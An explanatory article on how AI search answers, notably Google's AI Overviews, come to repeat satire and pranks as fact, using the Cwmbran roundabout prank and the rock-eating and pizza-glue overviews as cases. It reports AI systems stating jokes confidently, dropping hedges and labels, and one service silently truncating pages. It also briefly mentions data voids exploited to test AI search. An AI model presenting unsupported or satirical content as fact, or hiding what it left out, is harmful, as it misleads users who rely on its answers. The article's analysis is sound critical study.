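# Why AI search answers present satire and made-up content as fact

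## How an AI system turns web pages into an answer

Search engines and chatbots now answer many questions in prose instead of a list of links. The system fetches web pages for the question, and a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word, uses them to write the answer. The system usually adds links to some of those pages. The result is called a retrieval-based answer. The most widely seen kind is the AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its search results. More than a billion people were using it by March 2025, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). ChatGPT, Perplexity and other large assistants offer similar answers.

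AI search answers sometimes repeat a joke, a hoax or a planted page as fact, and sometimes include a detail that appears on none of their source pages. Journalists and researchers have documented many of these errors since 2024. The companies rarely disclose why a particular answer went wrong, so most explanations of individual errors are inferred from the general design of these systems, which is fairly well known.

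### From the question to the links

An AI search system first turns the user's question into search queries. In what Google calls "query fan-out", the model writes several related queries and the system runs them at the same time. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", which leads to queries such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". A page about herbicides can therefore enter the answer even though the user never asked about them. In the version of Gemini that Google offers to software developers, the model also decides beforehand whether a search would help, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

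Each query then goes to an index, a stored and searchable copy of the web. AI Overviews uses Google's ordinary search index and ranking systems to pick the pages.

Most of a web page, as a computer receives it, is material other than the article, such as menus, adverts, cookie notices and links to other stories, so software has to separate out the article text. AI search companies don't publish their rules for this, but researchers who study AI search have to do the same job with public tools. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) fetched the pages that two AI search systems had cited, kept the core article text, and cut it into overlapping blocks of about 100 words. Such a block is a passage, a piece of a page that the system gives the model instead of the whole page.

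Extracting a page's text and splitting it into passages can both separate a claim from its label, meaning any sign that the content is not meant as fact. A satire site's name in the banner, a section heading such as "Humour" or the date 1 April may be outside the article text and so be lost in extraction. A disclaimer in the last paragraph may survive extraction but end up in a different passage from the claim it disclaims. An April Fools story about Welsh roundabouts appeared in AI answers without its label, though any of several steps could have caused this.

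The system then ranks the candidate documents. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which studied ten AI search platforms from the outside, describes a component that scores these documents for relevance and credibility. The model receives the best of them along with the question and writes the answer.

Google explained in an earlier guide, *AI features and your website*, that its models identify further supporting pages while they generate a response. A link in the answer may therefore lead to a page that matches a sentence rather than the page the sentence came from. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which systems visited pages without citing them and cited pages they hardly used. Huang and colleagues found that Google's overviews cite forums and social media but draw on them about 22 percentage points less than on the average source cited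 for the same question. In May 2026, Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* reported that Google was placing more links next to the text they support, which makes checking easier but doesn't show where a sentence came from.

### The formula, and what it leaves out

The method goes back to Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and connected a search component, the retriever, to a language model. In a slightly simplified notation, their system gives each possible answer this probability:

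P(answer | question) = Σ_d P(d | question) × P(answer | question, d)

The upright bar means "given", d stands for one passage, and Σ_d means the sum of the results for all the passages the retriever returned (five or ten during training).

P(d | question) is the weight the system gives to passage d. One neural network turns the question into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each passage. The retriever multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A high total means the passage resembles text that answers such questions. The system then converts the totals into weights that sum to one.

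P(answer | question, d) is the probability that the language model writes this answer given the question and passage d. It is the product of the probabilities of each successive word or piece of a word in the answer.

Suppose a footbridge opened in 1934, and the council's website gives that date while a spoof local history gives 1832. Suppose also that the spoof's wording is closer to the question, so it gets a weight of 0.7 and the council's page gets 0.3. The model writes "1832" with probability 0.9 when given the spoof and 0.05 when given the council's page. The total probability of "1832" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645, so the wrong date is the most likely answer. If the council had no page, the spoof would get a weight of 1 and the total would be 0.9. The weights are relative, so a passage with no competitors gets all the weight, however bad it is.

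Neither term measures whether d is true. The first measures resemblance, and the second measures how likely the model is to write a given continuation. Lewis and colleagues trained their system on questions with correct answers, so it learned to favour passages that led to those answers. But this training can only teach the retriever what a passage containing an answer looks like, and a spoof history looks like one. Their system also searched Wikipedia, where spoofs are rarer than on the open web.

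Whether a claim is true can still affect the answer indirectly. A model that has learned to recognise spoofs may give "1832" a low probability even when the spoof is in its input, provided that the passage still has some spoof-like features. Developers can also train models for accuracy. Google wrote that training for AI Mode, its more conversational search product, rewards the model for statements that are likely to be accurate and that the inputs support.

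Search companies also add quality signals to the first term. Google says that after finding relevant content, it looks for signs of expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. It explains that sites with these traits are less likely to publish falsehoods, so a system that detects the traits will tend to return reliable pages. In 2019 Danny Sullivan, Google's search liaison, wrote that its systems could not verify the accuracy of content, in a post covered by Search Engine Land's *Content accuracy is not a ranking factor*. By 2024 he had softened the point. Search Engine Roundtable's *Does Google Search Know What Is Reliable Information* (2024) quotes him as writing that Google has systems that "try to detect if content has reliable information", and he also mentioned consensus about facts.

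These signals are proxies for truth, and probably good ones on most questions. They are weakest when a normally reliable site publishes a joke, because the site's reputation makes the joke seem more credible. Consensus doesn't help when only one page covers the subject. Readers also can't infer much from seeing a site cited often, because repeated citation alone doesn't show that a source is trustworthy, as Liu and colleagues point out.

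### Several searches and whole pages

The 2020 system searched once and then wrote its answer. Current systems often work in a loop, which *SoK*, a survey of the field (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), calls agentic retrieval. At each step, the model can issue a new query, reason about what it has found, use another tool, or stop and write the answer. Whatever it finds goes into a working memory, and the next query depends on what is stored there. Many systems can also open and read a full page.

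This should help the system recognize jokes, because a model that reads a whole article will have the disclaimer in its input, and one that can search again can look for a second source. But a false statement from the first search stays in the loop's memory and shapes the second query, which may then find only pages that share the false premise. Mishra and colleagues list compounding hallucinations among the main risks of the design. They also cite research in which language models overlooked relevant material in the middle of long inputs, where a disclaimer on a long page can easily end up.

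The formula only loosely fits these systems, because the model now usually receives many passages together instead of one at a time, and the choice of passages depends on earlier steps. The systems still have no term for truth, but the model is now more likely to have the evidence it would need to notice a joke.

### Faithful to a false page, or unfaithful to any page

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that an AI system presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses a narrower definition, "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which suits a chatbot that answers from memory. When a system retrieves web pages, a statement can be compared with the cited page as well as with the world, and the page may support a false statement or fail to support a true one.

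Suppose the system in the footbridge example cites only the spoof history. If it answers "1832", the answer is false but matches the page. This is a source error, in which the system accurately summarizes an inaccurate source. If it answers "1934", the answer is true, but the page gives a different date. This is an unsupported claim, a statement that the cited pages don't back, whether or not it is true. The model may have learned the right date in training. An answer of "1911" would be both unsupported and false.

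In practice, AI systems sometimes give true answers that the retrieved passages don't support. On one standard test, the system that Lewis and colleagues built correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. They reasonably counted this as an advantage, since an older system that could only copy words from a passage would have scored zero. Such an answer is less welcome to a reader who wants to check it against its source.

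Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*. They separate factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the real world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the text the model received. They think retrieval effectively reduces the first kind but that the second remains. That is plausible when the retrieved text is accurate, but if the text is a hoax, a model that follows it faithfully will repeat the hoax, so retrieval causes the factual error.

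Google designed AI Overviews to show only information supported by high-quality web results, and concludes that they generally don't hallucinate the way other language-model products might. This requirement guards against claims that no source supports, but errors in the sources can still get through unless the ranking keeps those sources out. Google acknowledges in the same document that its systems may misinterpret web content or miss context.

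### Why every answer sounds equally sure

Retrieval-based answers mostly repeat doubtful stories without the signs of doubt a person would usually give, partly because of how developers train language models. In the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word of existing text. OpenAI explains in its post *Why language models hallucinate* that the statements in that text aren't labeled true or false; the model gets only examples of fluent language. A sentence dating the bridge to 1832 is as fluent as one dating it to 1934. Later stages of training could teach a model to express doubt, but the usual tests reward guessing. The research paper behind the post, which has the same title, extends its analysis of errors to models that search.

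The rest of the reason is that models drop hedges when they rewrite text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports and asked them to paraphrase each one or rewrite it for ordinary readers. Another model judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty, and it agreed with the human consensus somewhat better than the average individual annotator did. In one example, a radiologist had named a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase stated that the disease was the cause.

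Paraphrasing changed the expressed certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model. When the models rewrote the sentences as newspaper copy, the figure rose to about 75% for the two worst. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4, the largest OpenAI model in the test, was an exception. In the newspaper task, it changed the certainty of 46% of sentences but raised it in only 15%, so it mostly erred towards caution. Adding an explicit instruction to preserve certainty, along with two other instructions, roughly balanced the errors in the two directions, but about 40% of the rewrites were still distorted.

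Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models and found a related loss. Some summaries turned a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general. For the same medical articles, the odds of such a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in summaries by human experts. The Claude models did best, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. Broad conclusions were more common when the prompt asked the models to avoid inaccuracies. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact rates are out of date.

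Neither experiment used a search engine, but Huang and colleagues did, with 11,000 real queries. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text when GPT-4o mini answered from memory, 1.5% when the same model searched the web, and 1.0% in Google's AI Overviews, which come from a different model. Words of certainty also fell, but less steeply. The study compared answers with and without search, not answers with their sources, so it doesn't show how many hedges the cited pages contained. The results do suggest that adding sources makes the prose more assertive, which is appropriate if the sources are reliable.

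None of this research involved satire. A model is presumably even more likely to drop a joke label than a word like "may", since the label is often outside the sentence the model is rewriting.

Models often hedge, but their hedging doesn't reliably track their underlying certainty, according to work reviewed in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). Asking a model how sure it is has not worked much better. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models rated their confidence in their own explanations at 94% on average, whether the explanations were good or bad.

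## How an April Fools label was lost in the case of the Welsh roundabouts

Cwmbran is a new town in south-east Wales with a lot of roundabouts. In 2018, Ben Black, a journalist who runs the community news site Cwmbran Life, began publishing an invented story every 1 April. One was about a Hollywood-style sign on a mountain and another about a nudist cold-water swimming club. In 2020 he wrote that Guinness World Records had recognised the town for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. Five years later, a Google AI Overview presented the record as real. The BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news* covered the case in April 2025, based mostly on what Black told its reporter.

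The joke reads like ordinary local news. Cwmbran Life (2020) compared the town with Milton Keynes, an English new town. It listed 130 roundabouts in 89 square kilometres for Milton Keynes, or 1.46 per square kilometre, and 33 in 12 square kilometres for Cwmbran, or 2.75. The arithmetic is correct, but Black told the BBC that he had made up the figure for Cwmbran and a quotation from a resident. The resident, "Brian Dougal", suggested new lyrics for the rap group Goldie Lookin' Chain and said his head was spinning when he opened the letter confirming the record.

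Black marked the story as a prank that afternoon. The next day he found that a larger national news website, which the BBC doesn't name, had taken it without his permission. He tried to get that version removed, but it was still online in 2025. On 1 April that year he searched for his old stories and came across the AI Overview, which claimed that Cwmbran "reportedly" had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. An article by LearnDrive, a website for learner drivers, appeared below it in the results with the same claim.

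Google told the BBC only that it was looking into it. Nobody outside the company knows which page the overview drew on. The BBC doesn't give the exact words of Black's search, or say whether the LearnDrive article was one of the overview's links or an ordinary search result. If the overview drew on Black's own page, Google's system lost the notice or didn't use it. If it drew on a copy, the copy probably had no notice, which would make the overview a source error.

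Black probably added the notice in 2020, since the BBC quotes him as saying "I changed it all the same day". Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool's Joke As True* says he added it after discovering the overview in 2025, but Silicon UK took its account from the BBC. In March 2026 the notice was a single line above the first sentence that read "This was our April Fool's Day story for 2020", though Black may have worded it differently in 2020.

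### What the copies left out

The news agency UPI published the story within hours. *Welsh town captured Guinness record for traffic roundabouts* (Hooper, 2020) is time-stamped 10:52 a.m. on 1 April, without a time zone. If that is US Eastern time, it was 3:52 p.m. in Wales, so Hooper could have read the page shortly before Black marked it, or could have missed the notice.

Hooper kept the two densities and a quotation about getting dizzy, and cut the song lyrics and the letter. These were the parts most likely to make a reader suspicious, so the UPI version looks more like news than the original. It still had two clues, the date and a credit to Cwmbran Life. ArcaMax's *Welsh town captured Guinness record for traffic roundabouts* (2020) is a copy of the UPI text that keeps the credit but omits "April 1" from the opening line. AOL's *This Welsh town reportedly has the world's highest concentration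 of roundabouts* (2020) is dated 2 April and doesn't mention Cwmbran Life. AOL's readers could not tell from the page that the story first appeared on April Fools' Day, or where to check it.

These pages show that other sites republished the claim without the label, but they don't prove that the overview used one of those copies. AOL's headline and the overview, as the BBC described it, both used the word "reportedly". That hints at a link, but the word is common and the model could have added it by itself. Copies were still online in 2025. When Silicon UK looked that April, Yahoo News UK still had a version from 2020, although UPI's own page seemed to have gone. ArcaMax's copy was still online in November.

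Copies also make a story look better supported than it is. A search for the record could turn up Cwmbran Life, Yahoo, AOL, ArcaMax and LearnDrive, which all go back to one man's joke, and a system that checks for agreement between sites might count them as five sources.

Losing the date matters particularly for April Fools stories, because the date is often the only sign at first that they are jokes. Cwmbran Life publishes real news for the rest of the year, so its name doesn't warn readers. A satire site's name labels every page as satire, but that label can also be lost, as happened when another website copied an Onion article about eating rocks.

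Researchers have observed some of the remaining ways to lose a label in other AI systems and can only infer the others. Nothing published shows that any of them affected the Cwmbran overview.

### Old versions in storage

AI companies may already have stored a page before its publisher adds a notice. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) measured how long such earlier versions stay in use. The researchers filled two websites with test pages, each containing unique, unguessable codes, then gave an AI service a page's address and asked it to quote a code. A correct answer showed that the service had read that part of the page. The websites' logs showed whether it had fetched the page for that question or used a stored copy.

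The main tests ran from September to November 2026 and covered the services that OpenAI, Anthropic (maker of Claude) and xAI (maker of Grok) sell to software developers. In one test, the researchers asked about a page, changed it, and asked again later. OpenAI's service began to return the new text after about 30 minutes. The other two still returned the old text a day or more later.

In about 60% of the follow-up questions, OpenAI's service fetched the changed page but answered from the old version. Chen and colleagues suspect that the service answers from its stored copy and uses the fetch only to update that copy for the next question, though they couldn't see inside the service.

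All three companies also share stored pages between customers. Suppose a site publishes a prank at 8:00 and adds a notice at 13:00 that the story is a joke. Someone asks an AI service about the story at 12:50, and the service stores the page. Someone else asks at 13:10 and gets an answer based on the stored version, which lacks the notice. OpenAI's service would fetch the page again at about 13:20, and might answer correctly then or on the next question. Anthropic's or xAI's might use the old version well into 2 April, when the date no longer suggests a joke.

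The publisher can do little to speed this up. Websites can send a Cache-Control instruction that states how long others may reuse a page. Chen and colleagues tried 19 different settings, and OpenAI and xAI ignored every one. Anthropic also ignored them all until mid-October 2026, when its service began fetching a new copy of test pages marked "no-store" for each question.

The same thing happens on real websites. When the researchers asked Anthropic's service about 90 homepages that change often, 65% of the answers relied on copies it had fetched over an hour earlier. For 7%, the copy was more than a week old. A week's delay matters more for an April Fools story than for an encyclopedia article because the story gets most of its attention on the first day.

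This mechanism is a poor explanation for the Cwmbran case. According to Black, the notice had been on the page for five years, far longer than any delay in the study. Chen and colleagues didn't test AI Overviews, which depend on Google's search index. The Google service they did test was almost always up to date when they asked it for public numbers that change every few seconds or minutes.

### Labels outside the readable text

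A system may have the latest version of a page and still discard the label when it extracts the article text. Most published research on extraction is about preparing training data for language models, not about search answers, but the task is much the same. The researchers want to keep only the article, and many labels don't count as part of it.

*AICC* (2025) presents a tool that first deletes elements such as headers and side boxes from the page's code because they rarely contribute to the main content. This step removes any label in the header. A small language model then sorts each remaining block of the page into main content or boilerplate, such as menus and footers.

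Older tools use simpler rules. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) describes one that judges each block of text by its length, how much of it is links, and how many very common words it contains. These rules work because article paragraphs are long and have few links. A one-line notice is short, and it may be mostly link text if it links to an explanation of the joke, so it resembles a menu item more than a paragraph.

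Better extraction would not necessarily solve this. Under the grading instructions in *ReScraper* (2026), an extractor gets a lower grade if it leaves part of a footer or a list of tags in the text. It would therefore get a better grade for deleting a blogger's "April Fools" tag than for keeping it, even though the tag clearly labels the post as a spoof for human readers.

Black's notice is in a safer place, as a line of ordinary text directly above the story. Most extractors would probably keep it, although it is a short block of nine or ten words.

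A label inside a picture is riskier because the model can read it only if the system processes the image or the publisher has described it in alt text, the written description that screen readers use. Writesonic, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, found that of six AI assistants, only Claude, Gemini and Copilot read alt text.

Many sites also add banners and pop-up messages with JavaScript, which runs in the reader's browser after the page arrives. Chen and colleagues tested how AI services handle such content, using pages with one code in ordinary text and four more supplied by a script. In some versions, a browser had to run the script to make the four codes readable. In others, they were in plain letters inside a script block. The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI always returned the code in the ordinary text and never returned the others. A person opening most of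 these pages in a browser would have seen all five.

Google seems to be an exception. According to its guide for website owners, Google can process content within JavaScript as long as the site doesn't block it. searchVIU's *Schema Markup and AI in 2025* (2025), a test by a search-marketing firm, supports this. The firm invented several products and used JavaScript to add one price to the page. Gemini found the price when it opened the page directly, and Google's AI Mode found it once the page was in Google's index. So a notice added by JavaScript might reach an AI Overview but not ChatGPT.

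Page length can matter too. Chen and colleagues placed codes at five depths, from the beginning to near the end, in pages of up to 2 MB. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services found all of them. xAI's service downloaded the whole page but returned only codes from the first 0.5 MB, so it would miss a disclaimer at the foot of a 1 MB page. It didn't tell the user that it had stopped there.

Few articles are that long. The text of a 900-word story is about 5 KB, a hundredth of the limit, and the median homepage the researchers measured was 158 KB, including its code. The limit is more likely to matter on a page with a very long comment thread or one that collects years of stories. Anthropic also lets developers set their own limit on how much of a page the model gets, and a low setting could cut off a disclaimer at the end of a much shorter article.

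### One passage out of three

Even if all the text survives extraction, the model may receive only some of it. Google tells website owners in its guide that they needn't divide their content into small pieces, because its systems can find the relevant piece of a page. When people ask about a prank's claim, the relevant piece is the one containing the claim, and the April Fools notice may be elsewhere on the page.

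Suppose a local site publishes a 900-word prank and an AI search system cuts it into three passages of 300 words. A user asks which town has the most roundabouts per square kilometre. The system scores each passage by how well it matches the question:

| Passage | Contents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "This is our April Fools' story", then the history of the town's roads | 0.60 |
| Record | The count, the density and the award | 0.85 |
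| Reactions | Comments from residents and a song | 0.40 |

If the system passes on only the best match, the model gets the record passage, which is 300 words written like serious news. A very capable model might find the story odd, but the passage doesn't include the April Fools notice.

If this were the only page, passing on two passages would include the opening, which contains the notice. But search systems rank passages from many pages together. Suppose a driving school and a news site have copied the story, and their versions score 0.80 and 0.75. The top three passages are now the record passage and the two copies, and the notice is fourth. A system that passes on four passages gives the model three that present the record as real and one that starts "This is our April Fools' story". The model then has to infer that the notice applies to a passage further down the same page and to the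 copies on two other websites.

The risk of error also depends on whether the model processes the passages together. The 2020 system that Lewis and colleagues built processed each passage separately and added up the weighted results. Suppose it retrieves the record passage with a weight of 0.7 and the opening with a weight of 0.3. The model names the prank town with probability 0.9 given the record passage, and 0.3 given the opening, which mentions the town but not the record. The total probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, so the error is still likely, because the model never processes the notice and the claim together. Most current systems put both in one input, where the notice can change how the model treats the claim, and the probability might fall to around 0.2.

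Developers can also attach the page's title to every passage, which adds only a few words each time. This works if the title is "April Fool: our town wins the roundabout record", because the record passage then includes the label and no other passage is needed. A title like "Our town wins the roundabout record" gives no warning, and adding it may even make the passage rank higher because it matches the question better. Hooper's and AOL's headlines both lack a warning. Having the system open the full page before it answers is more dependable, but it gives the model more text to process.

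Black's real story is only about 250 words long, so a system with 300-word passages would keep the notice and the claim together. Blocks of about 100 words, like those Huang and colleagues used to study AI search, could separate them. The first block would have the notice and a more general statement of the record. The sentence that gives Cwmbran 2.75 roundabouts per square kilometre begins just after the hundredth word, so it would probably be in the second block, without the notice. The system's choice between the blocks would then depend on how the user phrased the question.

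Splitting pages also makes a late correction less effective. Chen and colleagues point out that a retrieval system can store passages and answer from them without requesting the page again. When Black added a line at the top of his page, the sentences further down stayed the same, so even a system that checked the page every minute and updated every changed passage would still have had an unlabelled passage containing the record.

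Finally, the model may receive the notice but leave it out of the answer, just as models drop words like "may" when they rewrite a sentence. Papers about an invented disease, which stated that they were made up, test this better than the Cwmbran story does. The Cwmbran overview did keep a hedge, "reportedly", but the word means only that someone had reported the record, which was true. A reader would not take it to mean that the report was a joke.

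### Satire marks for software

Labels written for people are easily lost, so an obvious remedy is a label written for software. Publishers use schema.org, a shared vocabulary, to describe a page's contents in its code, for instance as a recipe or a news article. For years it has included the type SatiricalArticle. MetaCPAN's *SatiricalArticle* reproduces the definition, which covers articles that are mainly satirical and so "unlikely to be literally true". It also lists the type as "pending", meaning that the type is still outside schema.org's core vocabulary.

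Brickley (2012) raised the idea of a label for satire in a message to a public mailing list on web vocabularies, after a friend shared a fake story about the politician Mitt Romney. The friend had quickly checked that it looked real. The story's code described it only as an "Article". Brickley wondered whether a satirical type could catch on, but thought it probably couldn't. Satire sites get much of their traffic from people who share shocking stories believing they are true, so a label that slowed this down would lose them readers.

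Google once let news publishers submit a list of their articles in a special format and required them to mark satire in the list's genre field (Google, 2009). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google News Stopped Supporting Stock Tickers & Genre?* (2019) noted that the field had disappeared from the documentation by December 2019, a few months before Black published his story. A Google News help page from 2024 still offered a "Satire" label, which publishers could apply to a whole site or to one section, but Google treated it as a suggestion that its algorithms could override. The label suits The Onion, which is Google's own example, better than a news site that publishes one April Fools' story a year.

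Google's *Article (Article, NewsArticle, BlogPosting) structured data* lists the schema.org types that publishers should use for articles, and SatiricalArticle isn't among them. The page doesn't say what happens if a publisher uses SatiricalArticle anyway. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, has a genre code for satire, which its *Satire* (2020) dates to 7 April 2020, six days after Black's prank. Schema.org also has *SatireOrParodyContent*, a rating for images and videos. Under its definition, a satirical video that someone reshares without its context is more likely to count as "missing context" than as satire.

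A mark is useful only if the answering system reads it, and most of the evidence suggests that these systems don't. Publishers usually write schema.org descriptions in a format called JSON-LD, inside a script block that browsers don't display. In tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's services never returned a code from such a block, probably because they delete all scripts before the page reaches the model. About 40% of the popular homepages the researchers checked contain JSON-LD.

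searchVIU got the same result a year earlier with a price that appeared only in JSON-LD. None of the five AI systems in the test found it. The result tells us most about ChatGPT and Gemini, since Claude didn't find any prices on the page, including the visible ones. The firm also cautions that search engines may extract these descriptions when they index a page, so an AI Overview could benefit from them indirectly.

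One result points the other way. In February 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT & Perplexity Treat Structured Data As Text On A Page* described an experiment by the search consultant Mark Williams-Cook, who made a page where an address appeared only inside made-up, invalid markup. ChatGPT and Perplexity both gave the address when asked. Since the markup didn't follow any real vocabulary, he concluded that the systems had read it as ordinary text. Chen and colleagues tested a different OpenAI product, months later and on brand-new websites, and any of these differences might explain why their result was different. If some systems do read markup as text, the word "SatiricalArticle" could reach the model and serve as a clue, much as a sentence in the article would.

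These experiments didn't test SatiricalArticle, so we don't know whether any answer system acts on it. Google tells website owners in its guide that its AI features need no special schema.org markup, so it isn't asking publishers to add SatiricalArticle.

Black had none of the motives that worried Brickley, since he was happy to tell his readers that the story was a joke. But a satire mark in the code of his page would not have carried over to the versions that UPI and AOL wrote and published as news, because an editor who believes a story has no reason to mark it as satire.

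## Rocks, pizza glue and questions that only a joke answers

Google released AI Overviews to all US users in mid-May 2024, and within days people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. One overview recommended eating a small rock every day. Another, for the search "cheese not sticking to pizza", suggested adding glue to the sauce. According to the BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, a Google spokesperson called the errors "isolated examples" and said they generally came from very uncommon queries.

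The rocks answer was real, although many of the most popular screenshots were fakes. In Platformer's *Google's AI search setback*, the journalist Casey Newton wrote that he had confirmed a version recommending one to three rocks a day. Gruber (2024), a technology blogger, reproduced a longer version, which attributed the advice to geologists at UC Berkeley and said that rocks contain minerals and vitamins that help digestion. It added that "some say" eating pebbles regularly is a bad idea because they can get stuck in the large intestine.

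The advice came from a 2021 article in The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, but the overview cited the website of ResFrac, a geological software company, as the Irish news site The Journal reported. ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) consists of The Onion's headline, one paragraph of about 150 words and a link to the full article. The company posted it because the photo showed a geophysicist who advises the firm. In May 2024 it added an update that begins "Welcome to our AI visitors!" and thanks The Onion. The visible text above the update doesn't name The Onion, so the page probably had no readable label when Google's system used it. ResFrac did label the joke "Professor Zoback in The Onion" in a list of its blog posts, which appears beside its *Epistemic Challenges for Subsurface Engineering, Part II*.

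The missing label can't be the whole explanation, because the paragraph is obviously a joke. It recommends rocks of up to five pounds and ends with Americans going to hospital after trying to eat boulders. The overview left out the boulders but kept the claim about digestion. The version The Journal saw also kept a tip to hide rocks in ice cream and peanut butter. This was a source error, since the answer matched the page it cited.

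The glue advice came from Reddit, a discussion forum. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced it to a joke that a user had posted 11 years earlier. Both the joke and the overview recommended an eighth of a cup of glue.

### Google's explanation

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained the errors in a Google post at the end of May. She wrote that before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and few web pages discussed the question seriously. But a software company had republished a satirical article about it, so the overview "faithfully linked to one of the only websites that tackled the question".

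Reid called this a data void, a search for which little or no reliable content exists, so the search engine returns whatever does exist. The term comes from *Data Voids* (2018), by Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft and the institute Data & Society. One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page was mostly weather, property and directory sites that generate a page for every town in the country. Someone with a little skill in search optimisation could easily have put their own page among them.

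Golebiewski and boyd focused mainly on people who fill such gaps on purpose. Before reliable reports were available about a 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, for example, agitators spread the false claim that the gunman belonged to the left-wing movement Antifa. Nobody planned the rocks error. The Onion wrote a joke for its readers, ResFrac copied it to amuse its own, and the page happened to answer a question that someone later asked. Researchers have since created data voids deliberately to test AI search, with similar results.

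### Why a relevant page can be a joke

Satirists often present an absurd idea as settled advice. Geologists and doctors have little reason to write that people should eat no rocks, so a search for how many rocks to eat is more likely to turn up satire. The headline gives a number, a period of time and a group of experts, as a good answer to a question about diet might.

Experiments on retrievers, the components that find passages, suggest that the form of ResFrac's page also helped. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers like the one in the 2020 system and found that they ranked documents higher for being short, matching the question's wording, repeating names and putting information near the beginning. When a decoy combined these features but lacked the answer, the retrievers selected the document with the answer less than 10% of the time.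 ResFrac's page is short and states its claim in both the headline and the first sentence. Unlike the decoys, it also contains an answer. Google's ranking uses many more signals, so these results show only a tendency that it would have to correct.

The language model may then repeat the retriever's mistake. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of web paragraphs that disagreed about a contentious question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models sided with a paragraph substantially more often if the researchers added a sentence at the top saying that it was about the question. Adding scientific references did not help. The models couldn't judge the websites, because the researchers had removed addresses, dates and page headings and told the models to use only the text. But ResFrac's page would have looked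 reasonable even with its address.

That address also limits one obvious remedy, which is to give more weight to reliable sites. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes multiplying each document's similarity to the question by a score for the reliability of its type of source. With invented numbers, the method might work like this for the rocks question:

| Page | Similarity | Reliability | Product |
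|---|---|---|---|
| The joke on The Onion's site | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| A hospital's page on swallowed objects | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| The joke on a software company's site | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The method ranks the original joke last but still ranks the copy first. A geological company might deserve a high score when the question is about rocks.

The answer Gruber reproduced also included a sound warning about the large intestine, which may have come from a medical page or from the model's training. The overview credited the joke to Berkeley geologists and the medical fact to "some". The data void explains how the joke got into the answer, but not why the model put it ahead of the warning.

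### A page of links and a single answer

Google's ordinary search results included the same joke. One Foot Tsunami's *Warning* (2024), a blog post about the incident, noted that those results listed the source more clearly, so Google itself seemed less "confidently wrong". A reader who sees that dietary advice comes from a satire site or a software company has reason to doubt it before reading it.

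The other links on the page are also informative. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that an ordinary results page for a data void shows an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums and lacks reputable sources. A single written answer hides this. Three weeks after the launch, the information scientist Chirag Shah made a similar argument in *Are We Ok With "Overviews" For Our Information Needs?* (2024). He wrote that people who search the web apply common sense between finding a page and using it, and that a system that writes the answer for them takes away the context and variety of results they need to do so.

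Google had been picking out single answers long before AI Overviews. Its featured snippets, shown in boxes above the results, highlight a piece of text from one page. The Journal reproduced a post by Tom Warren, a technology journalist, who had found the advice about rocks in a featured snippet as well. Reid wrote that overviews were about as accurate as snippets in Google's tests, but gave no figure. The rocks case suggests that they also shared a weakness. But a snippet presents the text as an extract from a page, whereas the overview restated the joke in its own words, as a finding by geologists.

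### Pizza advice was not scarce

Cooks have written plenty about cheese sliding off pizza, a common problem, so a data void does not explain the glue suggestion. Futurism's *In Deep Dish* reported that the overview first gave ordinary advice, to mix cheese into the sauce, and suggested glue after that.

Reid put the glue answer in a group of errors separate from those she attributed to voids. In this group, overviews had used sarcastic or "troll-y" content from forums. She added that forums are often a good source of first-hand information but sometimes offer less helpful advice. Her explanation identifies the kind of page the system used, but not why it chose this comment over all the serious advice. Futurism was also puzzled by the choice, in a report that downes.ca reproduces in part, because the comment had only eight upvotes and the thread was obscure.

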